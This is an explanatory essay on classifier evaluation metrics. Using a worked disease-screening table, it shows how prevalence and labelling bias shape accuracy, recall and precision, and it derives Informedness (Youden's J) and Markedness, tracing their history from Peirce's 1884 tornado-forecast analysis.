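# Why accuracy, precision, recall and kappa can rise while Informedness falls

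## The two-by-two table, prevalence and bias

A binary classifier sorts cases into a positive and a negative class, such as patients with and without a disease. People usually score it by comparing its labels with the true ones, counting the hits and misses, and reporting a number such as accuracy, precision, recall or Cohen's kappa. One classifier can beat another on all four of these scores and still separate the two classes less well. *Evaluation* (Powers, 2020) gives a pair of tables in which this happens and attributes it to two quantities that affect the usual scores: how common the positive class is (prevalence) and how often the classifier assigns the positive label (bias). Powers prefers Informedness, which is the proportion of positive cases that the classifier labels positive minus the proportion of negative cases that it labels positive.

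### Four cells and six ratios

All of these measures are calculated from one two-by-two table. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) uses an invented table of 1,000 cases, which can be pictured as the results of screening 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have.

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 80 (TP) | 20 (FN) | 100 |
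| Truly negative | 90 (FP) | 810 (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

A true positive (TP) is a sick person the test flags, and a false negative (FN) is a sick person it misses. A false positive (FP) is a healthy person it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a healthy person it clears. Six ratios follow from the counts of these four outcomes.

| Ratio | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
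| Prevalence, π | share of all cases that are truly positive | 100 / 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Bias, β | share of all cases that the classifier labels positive | 170 / 1,000 | 0.17 |
| True positive rate (TPR), recall or sensitivity | share of truly positive cases that it labels positive | 80 / 100 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of truly negative cases that it labels positive | 90 / 900 | 0.10 |
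| Precision | share of positive labels that are correct | 80 / 170 | 0.471 |
| Accuracy | share of all labels that are correct | 890 / 1,000 | 0.89 |

Powers uses "bias" to mean only the tendency to give positive labels, not unfairness or statistical error.

TPR and FPR each divide by a row total, so each depends on only one true class, whatever the size of the other. Precision divides by a column total, which includes both classes. Suppose another 900 healthy people take the test and get the same results as the first 900. The false positives double to 180. The test is as good as before, and TPR and FPR don't change, but precision drops from 0.471 to 80/260, or 0.308.

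Prevalence, TPR and FPR are enough to rebuild the whole table, up to its size. Written as shares of all cases, the four cells are:

- TP: π·TPR = 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08
- FN: π·(1 − TPR) = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02
- FP: (1 − π)·FPR = 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09
- TN: (1 − π)·(1 − FPR) = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

Any ratio of counts is also a ratio of these shares, so these three numbers determine it. Accuracy is π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR), and precision is π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR). Powers reasons that four counts can vary in four ways, dividing by the total removes one, and any three ratios that do not duplicate each other determine the rest. For example, bias, precision and the share of negative labels that are correct would also work. The shares leave out the number of cases, which one needs to judge whether a result could be luck.

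Prevalence, TPR and FPR are a good choice because prevalence describes only the class mix, while TPR and FPR describe the classifier's behaviour on each class. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) makes the same choice for this reason, with specificity (1 − FPR) in place of FPR.

### Where bias comes from

The positive labels are the true positives plus the false positives. Adding their shares gives

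β = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR,

which for the screening test is 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17. The same equation, rearranged, is β = FPR + π·(TPR − FPR).

Prevalence, π, depends only on the true labels in the test set, so anyone who has them can calculate it before running a classifier. A researcher who assembles a test set that is half sick and half healthy has set π to 0.5, whatever the rate of the disease elsewhere. Bias depends on the classifier, its threshold and the data together. Most classifiers compute a score for each case and label it positive if the score reaches some threshold, so a lower threshold means more positive labels. Powers therefore describes bias as directly under the experimenter's control. That is right for a fixed set of cases, but the formula for β also includes π, and the experimenter does not control the population on which a classifier will be used.

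For an unchanged classifier, β is a straight line in π. It runs from FPR, when nobody is sick, to TPR, when everybody is, and its slope, TPR − FPR, is Informedness. For the screening test, β = 0.10 + 0.70π, so the test flags 10.7% of people when 1% are sick and 45% when half are. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) derives this line separately for each demographic group. It starts with the example of a hospital that trained a model on 2019 data and still uses it in 2023, after the disease has become more common in one group. By the paper's equation, the unchanged model will now flag a larger share of that group.

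The line causes particular trouble for people who use a classifier to measure prevalence. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) considers language models that judge other models' answers, where the share of answers flagged serves as the estimate of how often a model misbehaves. That share is β, but people want to know π, the true rate. The difference in β between two models equals the difference in π multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the screening test's rates, a true gap of ten percentage points would appear as seven.

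*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows when a judge overstates the share of correct answers and when it understates it. A judge that approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones overstates the share when the true share is below 0.75, and understates it above that. A judge that approves everything reports 100% whatever the true share is. The approval rate β equals the true share π when π = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). For the screening test, that value is one third, so at a prevalence of 0.10 the test flags more people than are sick.

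The equation can also be solved for prevalence, π = (β − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), a correction that Lee and colleagues trace to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Here it gives (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.10, the correct prevalence. The classifier must do better than guessing, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative, and the TPR and FPR used must be those of the population being measured.

### The guesser and the ROC plane

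Any classifier gets some of its labels right by luck, and the simplest way to see how many is to look at one that only guesses. Such a guesser labels cases positive at a fixed rate β, regardless of their true class. In *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022), the guesser labels a random sample of a chosen size positive and the rest of the dataset negative, without using any features.

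Its expected scores take one line each:

- Recall is β, because sick people get the positive label at the same rate as everyone else. FPR is β for the same reason.
- Precision is π, because the flagged cases are a random sample of all cases, and a share π of all cases are positive.
- Accuracy is πβ + (1 − π)(1 − β): the guesser is right about a share β of the positives and a share 1 − β of the negatives.

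A guesser that flags 170 of the 1,000 people in the screening table can expect 17 true positives and 747 true negatives. Its recall is then 0.17, its precision 0.10 and its accuracy 0.764, all well below the real test's 0.80, 0.471 and 0.89. But it can get perfect recall by flagging everyone (β = 1), or an accuracy of 0.90 by flagging no one (β = 0). That accuracy is higher than the test's, even though the test finds 80 of the 100 sick people and the guesser finds none.

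A guesser's expected accuracy changes with β at the rate 2π − 1, so whenever positives are the minority, accuracy rises as the guesser flags fewer cases and is highest when it flags none. Van de Bijl and colleagues calculate the best expected scores a guesser can achieve on several public datasets. On a bank marketing dataset where 11.7% of cases are positive, the best expected accuracy is 0.883. Changing β cannot improve a guesser's expected precision, which is π for every β above zero, but this baseline still changes with the class mix. Informedness and kappa both have an expected value of zero for a guesser at any β.

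The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) plane plots FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, so each classifier is a single point. The screening test is at (0.10, 0.80), and a perfect classifier is in the top left corner. Guessers have TPR = FPR = β, so they lie on the diagonal from the bottom left, where the guesser flags no one, to the top right, where it flags everyone. A classifier below the diagonal does worse than chance, and swapping its two labels moves it above. A point's vertical distance above the diagonal, 0.70 for the screening test, is again TPR − FPR. Lowering the threshold of a scoring classifier moves its point up, to the right, or both, tracing the ROC curve.

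Prevalence appears nowhere on the plane. One point stands for a whole family of tables, one for each class mix, and those tables can have very different precisions. Bias is missing as well, though it comes back as soon as one knows π. Dividing the equation for β by π gives

TPR + ((1 − π)/π)·FPR = β/π,

so for a given π the points of equal bias lie on parallel lines that slope downwards. At a prevalence of 0.10 the left side is TPR + 9·FPR. For the screening test it comes to 1.7, which is to say that the test flags 1.7 people for every person who is sick. Powers singles out the line where the sum is 1. There bias equals prevalence, and recall equals precision, because the two ratios then divide the same true positives by the same total.

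### Two things called a shift

People say that the data or the model "shifted" to describe two different events, both of which change β. In a prevalence shift, the same classifier is applied to a new mix of positives and negatives. In the other event, the mix stays the same, but somebody moves the classifier's threshold or retrains it so that it labels more or fewer cases positive.

| | π | TPR | FPR | β |
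|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test, original population | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Same test, population half sick | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Scoring classifier, threshold 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.136 |
| Same scores, threshold 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.193 | 0.269 |

The lower two rows use rates from another of Baygin and colleagues' constructed examples, which applies several thresholds to one set of scores for 2,000 test cases. On the ROC plane, the screening test stays at the same point in both its rows, while the scoring classifier moves up and to the right. A rise in the share of cases labelled positive is not enough to show whether the point has moved. That requires TPR and FPR, which can't be calculated without true labels.

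*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists three names for the first kind: label shift, prior probability shift and target shift. It formally defines this shift as a change in the proportions of the classes while the distribution of features within each class stays the same. In the screening example, more people are sick than before, but the sick people look the same as they did before.

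Prati and de Faria prove that under this condition TPR and FPR do not depend on prevalence. The share of cases that are true positives is π times the chance that the classifier flags a positive case, and the share that are false negatives is π times the chance that it does not. TPR is the first share divided by the sum of the two, so π cancels. For FPR, the factor 1 − π cancels in the same way. If the new patients have milder symptoms, the condition fails, and the test may well catch fewer of them because the cases themselves have changed, not because prevalence has shifted.

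In practice, prevalence and TPR often change together. Prati and de Faria note that a classifier which keeps learning from recent data may adapt to recent class proportions, so its TPR changes with prevalence even though neither quantity appears in the other's formula. Averaging over time can further obscure these changes. In a small example of theirs, recall for one class falls from 3/4 to 1/2 as its prevalence falls from 1/2 to 1/8. A running estimate that favours recent cases still gives a recall of 5/8, because the earlier period had more positives and so carries more weight.

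Comparisons between models can also mislead when the models label different numbers of cases positive. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) tests classifiers on medical data in which positives are more common in the target population than in the training population. With every threshold fixed at 0.5, the new method beat the baseline on a diabetes dataset by 0.089 in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, and the confidence interval for the difference was well above zero. But the two models differed in how many cases they labelled positive. When the baseline's threshold was also tuned, using only data from the training population, the advantage disappeared.

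## Informedness: what it measures and where it comes from

In symbols, Informedness is

J = TPR − FPR.

The screening test has a J of 0.70. A perfect classifier has a J of 1, a guesser has an expected J of 0, and a classifier that gets every label wrong has a J of −1. Swapping a classifier's two labels changes the sign of J but not its size.

### The same number in other forms

The share of healthy people whom the test clears is 1 − FPR, so J is also TPR + (1 − FPR) − 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, which for the screening test is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85. J is twice balanced accuracy minus one, so the two measures always rank classifiers in the same order. They differ only in scale, with a guesser expected to score 0.5 on balanced accuracy and 0 on J.

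J is a point's height above the diagonal of the ROC plane. Lines from the point to the bottom left and top right corners form a triangle of area J/2 with the diagonal. The area under these two lines is the half square below the diagonal plus the triangle. For J = 0.70, this is 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85, which equals balanced accuracy. Powers therefore writes J as 2·AUC − 1, where AUC is the area under the curve. This is correct only for a curve drawn through a single point. The AUC usually reported for a scoring classifier covers all its thresholds, so it does not determine J at any one of them.

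J is also the slope of a regression line. Write 1 for positive and 0 for negative, both for the true class and for the label, and fit a straight line that predicts the label from the true class. Since the true class has only two values, the least-squares line passes through the average label at each of them, 0.10 for healthy people and 0.80 for sick people. It rises by 0.70 over a distance of 1. (It is the same line that gave bias as a function of prevalence.) The textbook formula for a slope, covariance divided by variance, gives

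J = (π·TPR − π·β) / (π(1 − π)) = (0.08 − 0.017) / 0.09 = 0.70.

The numerator is the share of true positives minus the share expected from guessing with the same bias, which here is 80 people per 1,000 minus 17. The denominator depends only on the class mix. Fitting the line to predict the true class from the label instead gives a different slope, which Powers calls Markedness.

*Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) derives J by counting correct labels, both positive and negative. The screening test labels 890 people correctly. A guesser who also flags 170 people can expect 764 correct labels, so 126 are due to skill. A perfect test would flag 100 people and label all 1,000 correctly. A guesser who flags 100 can expect 820 correct labels, which leaves 180 due to skill. J is the screening test's skill as a share of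 the perfect test's, 126/180 = 0.70.

### A fair bet

Powers calls the measure "Bookmaker Informedness" because he first derived it from betting. Each label can be seen as a bet on a case's true class, placed with a bookmaker who offers fair odds. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017), a paper on sports betting, defines fair odds as odds with an expected payoff of zero. A winning bet then returns one divided by the probability of the outcome for each unit staked, so a win on an even chance returns 2 units.

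One person in ten is sick in the screening example. A bet of 1 on "sick" therefore pays back 10 if it wins, for a profit of 9. A bet of 1 on "healthy" pays back 1/0.9, for a profit of one ninth. Either bet loses 1 if it is wrong. In general, a winning bet of 1 on a class that makes up a share p of the cases earns a profit of (1 − p)/p.

A guesser who bets on that class wins with probability p, since the guess has nothing to do with the case. The expected return is

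p·(1 − p)/p − (1 − p)·1 = 0.

This is true of both classes, so it makes no difference how often the guesser picks each one. A guesser who flags no one has an accuracy of 0.90 but wins one ninth on each of 900 cases and loses 1 on each of the other 100, for a total of zero.

The screening test does better:

| Outcome | People | Return on each bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, flagged | 80 | +9 | +720 |
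| Sick, missed | 20 | −1 | −20 |
| Healthy, flagged | 90 | −1 | −90 |
| Healthy, cleared | 810 | +1/9 | +90 |
| All | 1,000 | | +700 |

It wins 700 on 1,000 bets, or 0.70 per bet. To see that the mean return is always J, multiply each cell's share of cases by its return. The positive labels contribute

π·TPR·(1 − π)/π − (1 − π)·FPR = (1 − π)·J,

and the negative labels contribute

(1 − π)(1 − FPR)·π/(1 − π) − π·(1 − TPR) = π·J.

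The two add up to J. When positives are rare, most of the winnings come from the positive labels. Here, bets on "sick" account for 630 of the 700, although they make up only 170 of the 1,000 bets.

The derivation needs odds that match the class mix of the cases being scored. If the bookmaker still offers odds for 10% sick when 20% of people are sick, a guesser who always bets on "sick" earns 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 = 1 per bet, more than the real test earned. Powers avoids this mismatch by estimating the prevalences from the table itself.

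Powers's own formula, which covers any number of classes, uses different stakes. A positive label wins β/π if it is right and loses β/(1 − π) if it is wrong, and negative labels follow the same rule with their own shares. For the screening test, a positive label wins 1.7 or loses 0.19. The odds are still nine to one and the mean return is still 0.70, but the positive labels and the negative labels now each average 0.70. The choice of stakes does not change the mean return when there are two classes, but with three equally common classes a perfect classifier would earn 2 per bet at unit stakes and 1 at Powers's stakes.

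### Knowing or guessing

Powers also defines J as the probability that a prediction is informed, as opposed to a matter of chance. A simple model gives this definition its meaning. For each case, the classifier knows the true class with probability B and labels the case correctly. Otherwise it guesses, and it guesses "positive" at a rate g that does not depend on the true class. Then

TPR = B + (1 − B)·g,

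FPR = (1 − B)·g,

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves J = B. The guess rate follows from the line for FPR: g = FPR/(1 − J).

For the screening test B is 0.70 and g is 0.10/0.30, or one third. The model then accounts for every person in the table:

| | Known | Guessed positive | Guessed negative | Flagged in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sick people | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 900 healthy people | 630 | 90 | 180 | 90 |

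The fit is exact, as it would be for any better-than-chance test, because the model has two adjustable numbers to match two rates. Since 1 − J is the sum of the two error rates, FPR and 1 − TPR, the guess rate g is FPR divided by that sum, so it always lies between 0 and 1. (If J is 1, there are no errors and the classifier never guesses.) The exact fit is therefore no evidence that a classifier really works this way.

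Most classifiers don't label some cases with certainty and the rest at random. Suppose the screening test measures a substance in the blood and flags everyone above a fixed level. If it ran again on the same samples, it would flag the same 170 people. A test that labelled about 300 people at random, afresh each time, would change the label for about 133 of them. Telling the two tests apart therefore takes a second run, because both can produce the same table from a single run.

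Even a second table from another threshold may not help. Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.28 on the fixed scores of the previous section's classifier barely changes J, from 0.76 to 0.757. The true and false positive rates at those two thresholds look just like those of a classifier that classifies 76% of cases from information and guesses the rest, with the share of positive guesses raised from 25% to 79%.

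The model also assumes that the classifier is equally likely to make an informed decision about a sick person and a healthy one. Without this assumption, the table no longer determines how many decisions are informed. A test that makes informed decisions about 75% of the sick and 50% of the healthy, and otherwise guesses "sick" 20% of the time, also flags 80 of the 100 sick people and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, but only 52.5% of its decisions are informed. A test that makes informed decisions about 78% of the sick and none of the healthy, and otherwise guesses "sick" 10% of the time, produces the same table with only about 8% of its decisions informed. All of these tests have a J of 0.70.

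"The probability of an informed decision" thus describes one imaginary classifier that has the same rates as the real one. The return per bet is a better-supported interpretation because it follows from the table alone.

### From tornado forecasts to Powers

The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce published the know-or-guess model in *Science* in November 1884. Earlier that year J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, had reported that more than 95% of his tornado forecasts were correct, and several critics proposed better ways to score them. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes Peirce's method. Peirce assumed that an infallible method had made some fraction of the forecasts and a random method the rest, solved for the infallible fraction, and got TPR − FPR. For Finley's forecasts, this fraction was 0.523.

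Peirce also stated the principle that two forecasting methods are equally successful if they produce the same four counts in the long run. This partly answers the objection to the model. By this principle, it doesn't matter whether Finley really alternated between certainty and guesswork, because a forecaster who did would have had the same record. But the principle gives no reason to compare Finley with that forecaster rather than with one who foresees tornadoes and quiet days at different rates.

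In the same short paper, Peirce gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. Beh's *Looking Into the i of the Storm* places this work 15 to 20 years before Francis Galton and Karl Pearson made their major contributions to the study of association in such tables.

Researchers in other fields later rediscovered the measure. W. J. Youden proposed it for diagnostic tests in 1950, and medical researchers call it the Youden index or Youden's J. Ebert and Milne list other names for it: the Kuipers skill score (1965) and the true skill statistic (1987) in meteorology, and recall minus fallout in information retrieval, where it had advocates in the 1960s but the field came to prefer F1.

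Psychologists arrived at Informedness by studying how people learn associations. Their standard measure, ΔP, is the probability of an outcome when a cue is present minus its probability when the cue is absent. If the cue is a positive test result and the outcome is the disease, ΔP is the disease rate among people who test positive minus the rate among people who test negative, which is Markedness. Informedness, or J, is the backward version, ΔP', which Perruchet and Peereman proposed in a 2004 article on how people process syllables. It is the probability of the cue when the outcome is present minus its probability when the outcome is absent.

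Powers sees the link to psychology as a point in the measure's favour. *The Problem with Kappa* (Powers, 2012) even suggests that human association is "in some sense optimal". But the finding Powers cites in *Evaluation* is that ΔP predicts people's judgements of association well, which supports Markedness more directly than J.

Powers derived Informedness from the bookmaker analogy in a 2003 conference paper, *Recall and Precision versus the Bookmaker*. A 2007 technical report, later published as a journal article (Powers, 2011), works out the two-class case, adds Markedness, and identifies J with ΔP' and with the area under a one-point ROC curve. It also relates J to weighted relative accuracy, which the computer scientist Peter Flach had analysed on the ROC plane. In Powers's scaling, weighted relative accuracy is 4π(1 − π)·J. The two measures rank classifiers identically on a single test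 set, where π is fixed, but can disagree across test sets because the factor 4π(1 − π) shrinks as either class becomes rare. The factor is 1 when the classes are equal and 0.36 at a prevalence of 0.10, where the screening test has a weighted relative accuracy of 0.252.

### The prophet and the Djinn

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, quoted by Ebert and Milne, objected to Peirce's derivation almost at once. He pointed out in 1885 that one could replace the infallible prophet with an omnipotent Djinn, who makes the weather match some of the predictions and leaves the rest of the weather to chance. The same reasoning then gives a different measure, which Powers later named Markedness. Treating forecasts as a mix of knowledge and chance therefore leads to J only if one also assumes that the events, rather than the predictions, stay fixed.

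Ebert and Milne argue that a forecaster's job is to fit predictions to the world. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes butter, the mistake is in the record. A forecaster is like the detective, so a fair score treats the numbers of tornadoes and quiet days as given and measures how well the forecasts matched what happened. TPR and FPR do this because each is a share of one true class.

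This is a good argument for judging the forecaster. It is weaker for someone who has just received a forecast, or a positive test result, and wants to know how far to trust it, because that person knows the predicted label but is uncertain of the true class.

### The case for J, premise by premise

The case for J as a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes rests on three requirements:

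1. Every guesser should have an expected score of zero, however often it says "positive" and whatever the class mix.
2. A prevalence shift, which leaves TPR and FPR unchanged, should leave the score unchanged.
3. The score should treat both classes alike, so that it stays the same if one swaps which class is called positive, in the true classes and the labels together.

J = TPR − FPR meets all three requirements. It is zero for guessers, because their TPR equals their FPR. Its formula does not include prevalence. Swapping the class names turns TPR into 1 − FPR and FPR into 1 − TPR, which leaves J unchanged.

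Other scores meet them too, including the odds ratio skill score, which meteorologists also use. It is (R − 1)/(R + 1), where R is the odds that the test flags a sick person, TPR/(1 − TPR), divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one, FPR/(1 − FPR). For the screening test, R is 4 divided by 1/9, or 36, and the score is 0.946. A more cautious test that flags 60% of the sick and 2% of the healthy has an R of 73.5 and a higher score of 0.973, even though its J is lower (0.58 versus 0.70).

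Ebert and Milne reject the odds ratio skill score because it can give an imperfect test a perfect score. A test that flags one in a hundred sick people and no healthy people scores 1, the same as a perfect test, while its J is 0.01. That is a strong reason to avoid this score, but it doesn't rule out other alternatives to J.

A requirement about mixtures singles out J. Suppose a clinic gives one test to a random half of its patients and another test to the rest. The TPR and FPR of the whole programme are the averages of the two tests' rates. If we require the programme's score to be the average of the two tests' scores too, and require that a prevalence shift leave the score unchanged, then the score must have the form a·TPR + b·FPR + c. A guesser who flags no one scores c, and one who flags everyone scores a + b + c. If both must score 0, then c = 0 and b = −a. If a perfect classifier must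 score 1, then a = 1 and the score is TPR − FPR, which is J. Powers remarks that linearity makes the measure unique, and the betting derivation already assumes linearity because returns on bets average in the same way. Someone who doesn't care how mixtures score has no such reason to prefer J.

### How J weighs the two kinds of error

J gives the two classes equal weight, so each person in the smaller class counts for more than each person in the larger one. It is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so in the screening example each missed patient lowers it by 1/100 and each false alarm by 1/900. One miss counts as much as nine false alarms. In general, a miss counts (1 − π)/π times as much as a false alarm, which is the number of negatives for each positive.

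Ebert and Milne count this as a merit when the positive class is a rare and severe event such as an avalanche. They compare two forecasts that each get 505 cases right and 6 wrong:

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct all-clears | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 0.823 |
| Forecast B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.498 |

Both forecasts have an accuracy of 98.8%. J is higher for forecast A, which misses one event while forecast B misses five, because a miss lowers J more than a false alarm does when events are rare. People who live below the slope would probably also prefer A. But Ebert and Milne concede that this weighting would become a drawback if the severe event were common. At a prevalence of 0.90, one false alarm lowers J as much as nine misses, even though missing an avalanche is just as dangerous.

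The weighting can also mislead people into thinking that rarity alone brings J close to TPR. The screening test's J stays 0.10 below its TPR however rare the disease becomes, as long as the test keeps flagging 10% of healthy people. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that J tends toward TPR when events are rare, because correct all-clears dominate the table. This is true of Finley's forecasts, whose FPR was under 3%.

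The requirements give no reason to think that a miss does as much harm as nine false alarms for the disease in question. The number nine comes from the class mix, and would be nineteen if 5% of people were sick. Requiring every guesser to score zero even conflicts with most views about the harm that errors do. Suppose a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. Among the 1,000 people, flagging no one then does as much harm as 5,000 false alarms, while flagging everyone causes only 900. J scores both as zero because both are guessers, but a clinic that had to choose between them would prefer to flag everyone.

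## Recall and precision: which moves with prevalence and which with bias

A guesser has an expected J of zero but an expected recall of β and an expected precision of π. Powers rewrites recall and precision as these scores plus a term for skill, which shows how each depends on prevalence and bias.

### Recall: bias plus discounted skill

Bias is β = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR. Subtracting it from TPR leaves

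TPR − β = (1 − π)·(TPR − FPR) = (1 − π)·J.

Recall is another name for TPR, so

recall = β + (1 − π)·J.

For the screening test, recall is 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.80. Someone who flagged 170 of the 1,000 people at random would find 17 of the 100 sick people on average. The test also flags 170 people but finds 80 of the sick ones, 63 more than guessing, because it can distinguish sick people from healthy ones.

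The factor 1 − π reduces how much J adds to recall. A perfect test flags exactly the people who are sick, so its bias equals π. Randomly flagging the same number of people already gives an expected recall of π, so skill can add only the remaining 1 − π.

### Precision: prevalence plus discounted Markedness

The formula for precision comes from the same argument with the true classes and the labels exchanged. Among the 170 people whom the test flags, the disease rate is 80/170, or 0.4706, which is the precision. Among the 830 whom it clears, the rate is 20/830, or 0.0241. Markedness is the difference between these two rates:

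M = 0.4706 − 0.0241 = 0.4465.

It also equals precision plus the share of negative labels that are correct, minus one. The average of the two disease rates, weighted by the sizes of the groups, is the prevalence. Subtracting that average from precision leaves (1 − β)·M, so

precision = π + (1 − β)·M,

which here is 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.4465 = 0.471. A guesser has an expected M of zero, so only π remains.

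In *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, Linn and Grunau (2006) propose the same quantity under another name and interpret it as what a patient learns from the test. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.10 to 0.471, a gain of 0.371. A negative result raises the probability of being healthy from 0.90 to 0.976, a gain of 0.076. The two gains add up to M.

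J and M have the same numerator, the covariance between true class and label, so π(1 − π)·J = β(1 − β)·M. The square root of J·M is the Matthews correlation. J and M are equal when bias equals prevalence. The screening test flags more people than are sick, and its M is lower than its J.

### How each measure goes wrong

| | π | β | Recall | Precision | J | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.471 | 0.70 | 0.446 |
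| Same test, half the people sick | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.889 | 0.70 | 0.707 |
| Everyone flagged | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0 | undefined |

Recall doesn't change when prevalence shifts, but flagging everyone raises it to 1. Precision can't be inflated that way, but it nearly doubles in the second row even though the test has not improved.

Recall changes only with bias, while precision changes with prevalence and, when the classifier has some skill, with bias too. For example, the scoring classifier that Baygin and colleagues constructed has a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.353 at a threshold of 0.28. Raising the threshold to 0.50 lowers recall to 0.82 and raises precision to 0.603.

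The effect of prevalence is largest when positives are rare. Take a test with a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.01, and give it to 100,000 people:

| | Half are sick | One in 1,000 is sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 50,000 | 100 |
| True positives | 49,500 | 99 |
| False positives | 500 | 999 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| J | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| M | 0.98 | 0.09 |

In the second population, ten out of eleven alarms are false. The odds that a flagged person is sick equal the odds before the test multiplied by TPR/FPR, which is 99 for this test. Odds of 1 to 999 become 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds are even and precision is 0.5.

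*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) concludes that precision collapses for rare events unless the model makes far fewer false positives. In the example's second population, the test would have to cut its false alarms from 999 to 1 to bring precision back to 0.99. That would raise J only from 0.98 to just under 0.99. Missing one more sick person would lower J by about as much, because at this prevalence one miss changes J as much as 999 false alarms.

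M falls along with precision, even though Powers calls both J and M unbiased. Unlike J, which is stable when the mix of true classes changes, M is stable when the mix of predicted labels changes. Suppose an auditor re-examines all 170 people the screening test flagged but only a tenth of those it cleared, and finds that 2 of these 83 people are sick. The disease rate in each group is the same as before, so precision is still 0.471 and M is still 0.446. But recall in the audited sample is 80/82, or 0.976, and J falls from 0.70 to 0.449.

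### One detector, three precisions

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect of prevalence on real data. Their detector looked for economic announcements in the prices of US stock-index futures. It accepted a window of time if the price moved sharply within two minutes. Official records of inflation, employment and interest-rate announcements then showed which detections were real. The researchers ran the detector on three sets of candidate windows:

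| Candidate windows | Number | Prevalence | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| First Fridays of the month | 200 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 1,569 | 0.105 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Averaging the first two precisions gives 0.955, but the measured precision on the third set was 0.183. Huang and colleagues calculated 0.177 from the third set's prevalence and TPR and an FPR of 0.361, which they derived from the detector's rule. Someone about to use the detector on new data might not know the TPR, but using the 0.90 from the Federal Reserve meetings still gives 0.23, which is far closer to the measured value than 0.955 is.

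The detector had perfect precision on the first set because every window there contained an announcement, so it could not raise a false alarm. Its precision would have been 1.00 no matter how many empty windows it would accept elsewhere, and the researchers estimate that it accepts more than a third of them. J is undefined on that set because FPR is zero divided by zero, but people would at least have seen from the missing value that the test was incomplete.

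### Does lower prevalence raise recall?

Powers writes that lower prevalence increases recall "for a constant level of unbiased performance", which seems to contradict the claim that recall doesn't depend on prevalence. Collot and colleagues list recall among prevalence-dependent measures, but later in the same paper call it prevalence-independent.

Both claims are correct, but they hold different things constant. In recall = β + (1 − π)·J, lowering π does raise recall if β and J stay the same. For an unchanged test, however, β does not stay the same. Suppose the prevalence in the screening example falls from 0.10 to 0.05:

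| | π | β | FPR | J | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.100 | 0.70 | 0.800 | 0.471 |
| Fewer sick, same test | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.70 | 0.800 | 0.296 |
| Fewer sick, same β and J | 0.05 | 0.170 | 0.135 | 0.70 | 0.835 | 0.246 |

In the second row, bias falls by 0.035 because there are fewer sick people to flag. The skill term, (1 − π)·J, rises by the same amount, so recall stays at 0.80. The third row shows the case in Powers's sentence. To keep flagging 17% of people when fewer are sick, the clinic must flag a larger share of both the sick and the healthy, which requires a different classifier or a different threshold. The clinic's point on the ROC plane moves up and to the right, parallel to the diagonal.

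Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, distinguish between labelling every case above a fixed score positive and labelling a fixed percentage of cases positive, starting from the highest scores. A clinic with a fixed number of follow-up appointments might well use the second rule, under which a person's label depends on everybody else's score. This rule keeps β constant, so a change in prevalence can change recall. It doesn't keep J constant, because J usually changes with the threshold.

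The formula for precision can be misread in a similar way. If M and β are constant, precision rises by exactly as much as prevalence. But in the table, the unchanged test's precision falls by 0.175 when prevalence falls by only 0.05, because M also falls.

### F1 and the word "water"

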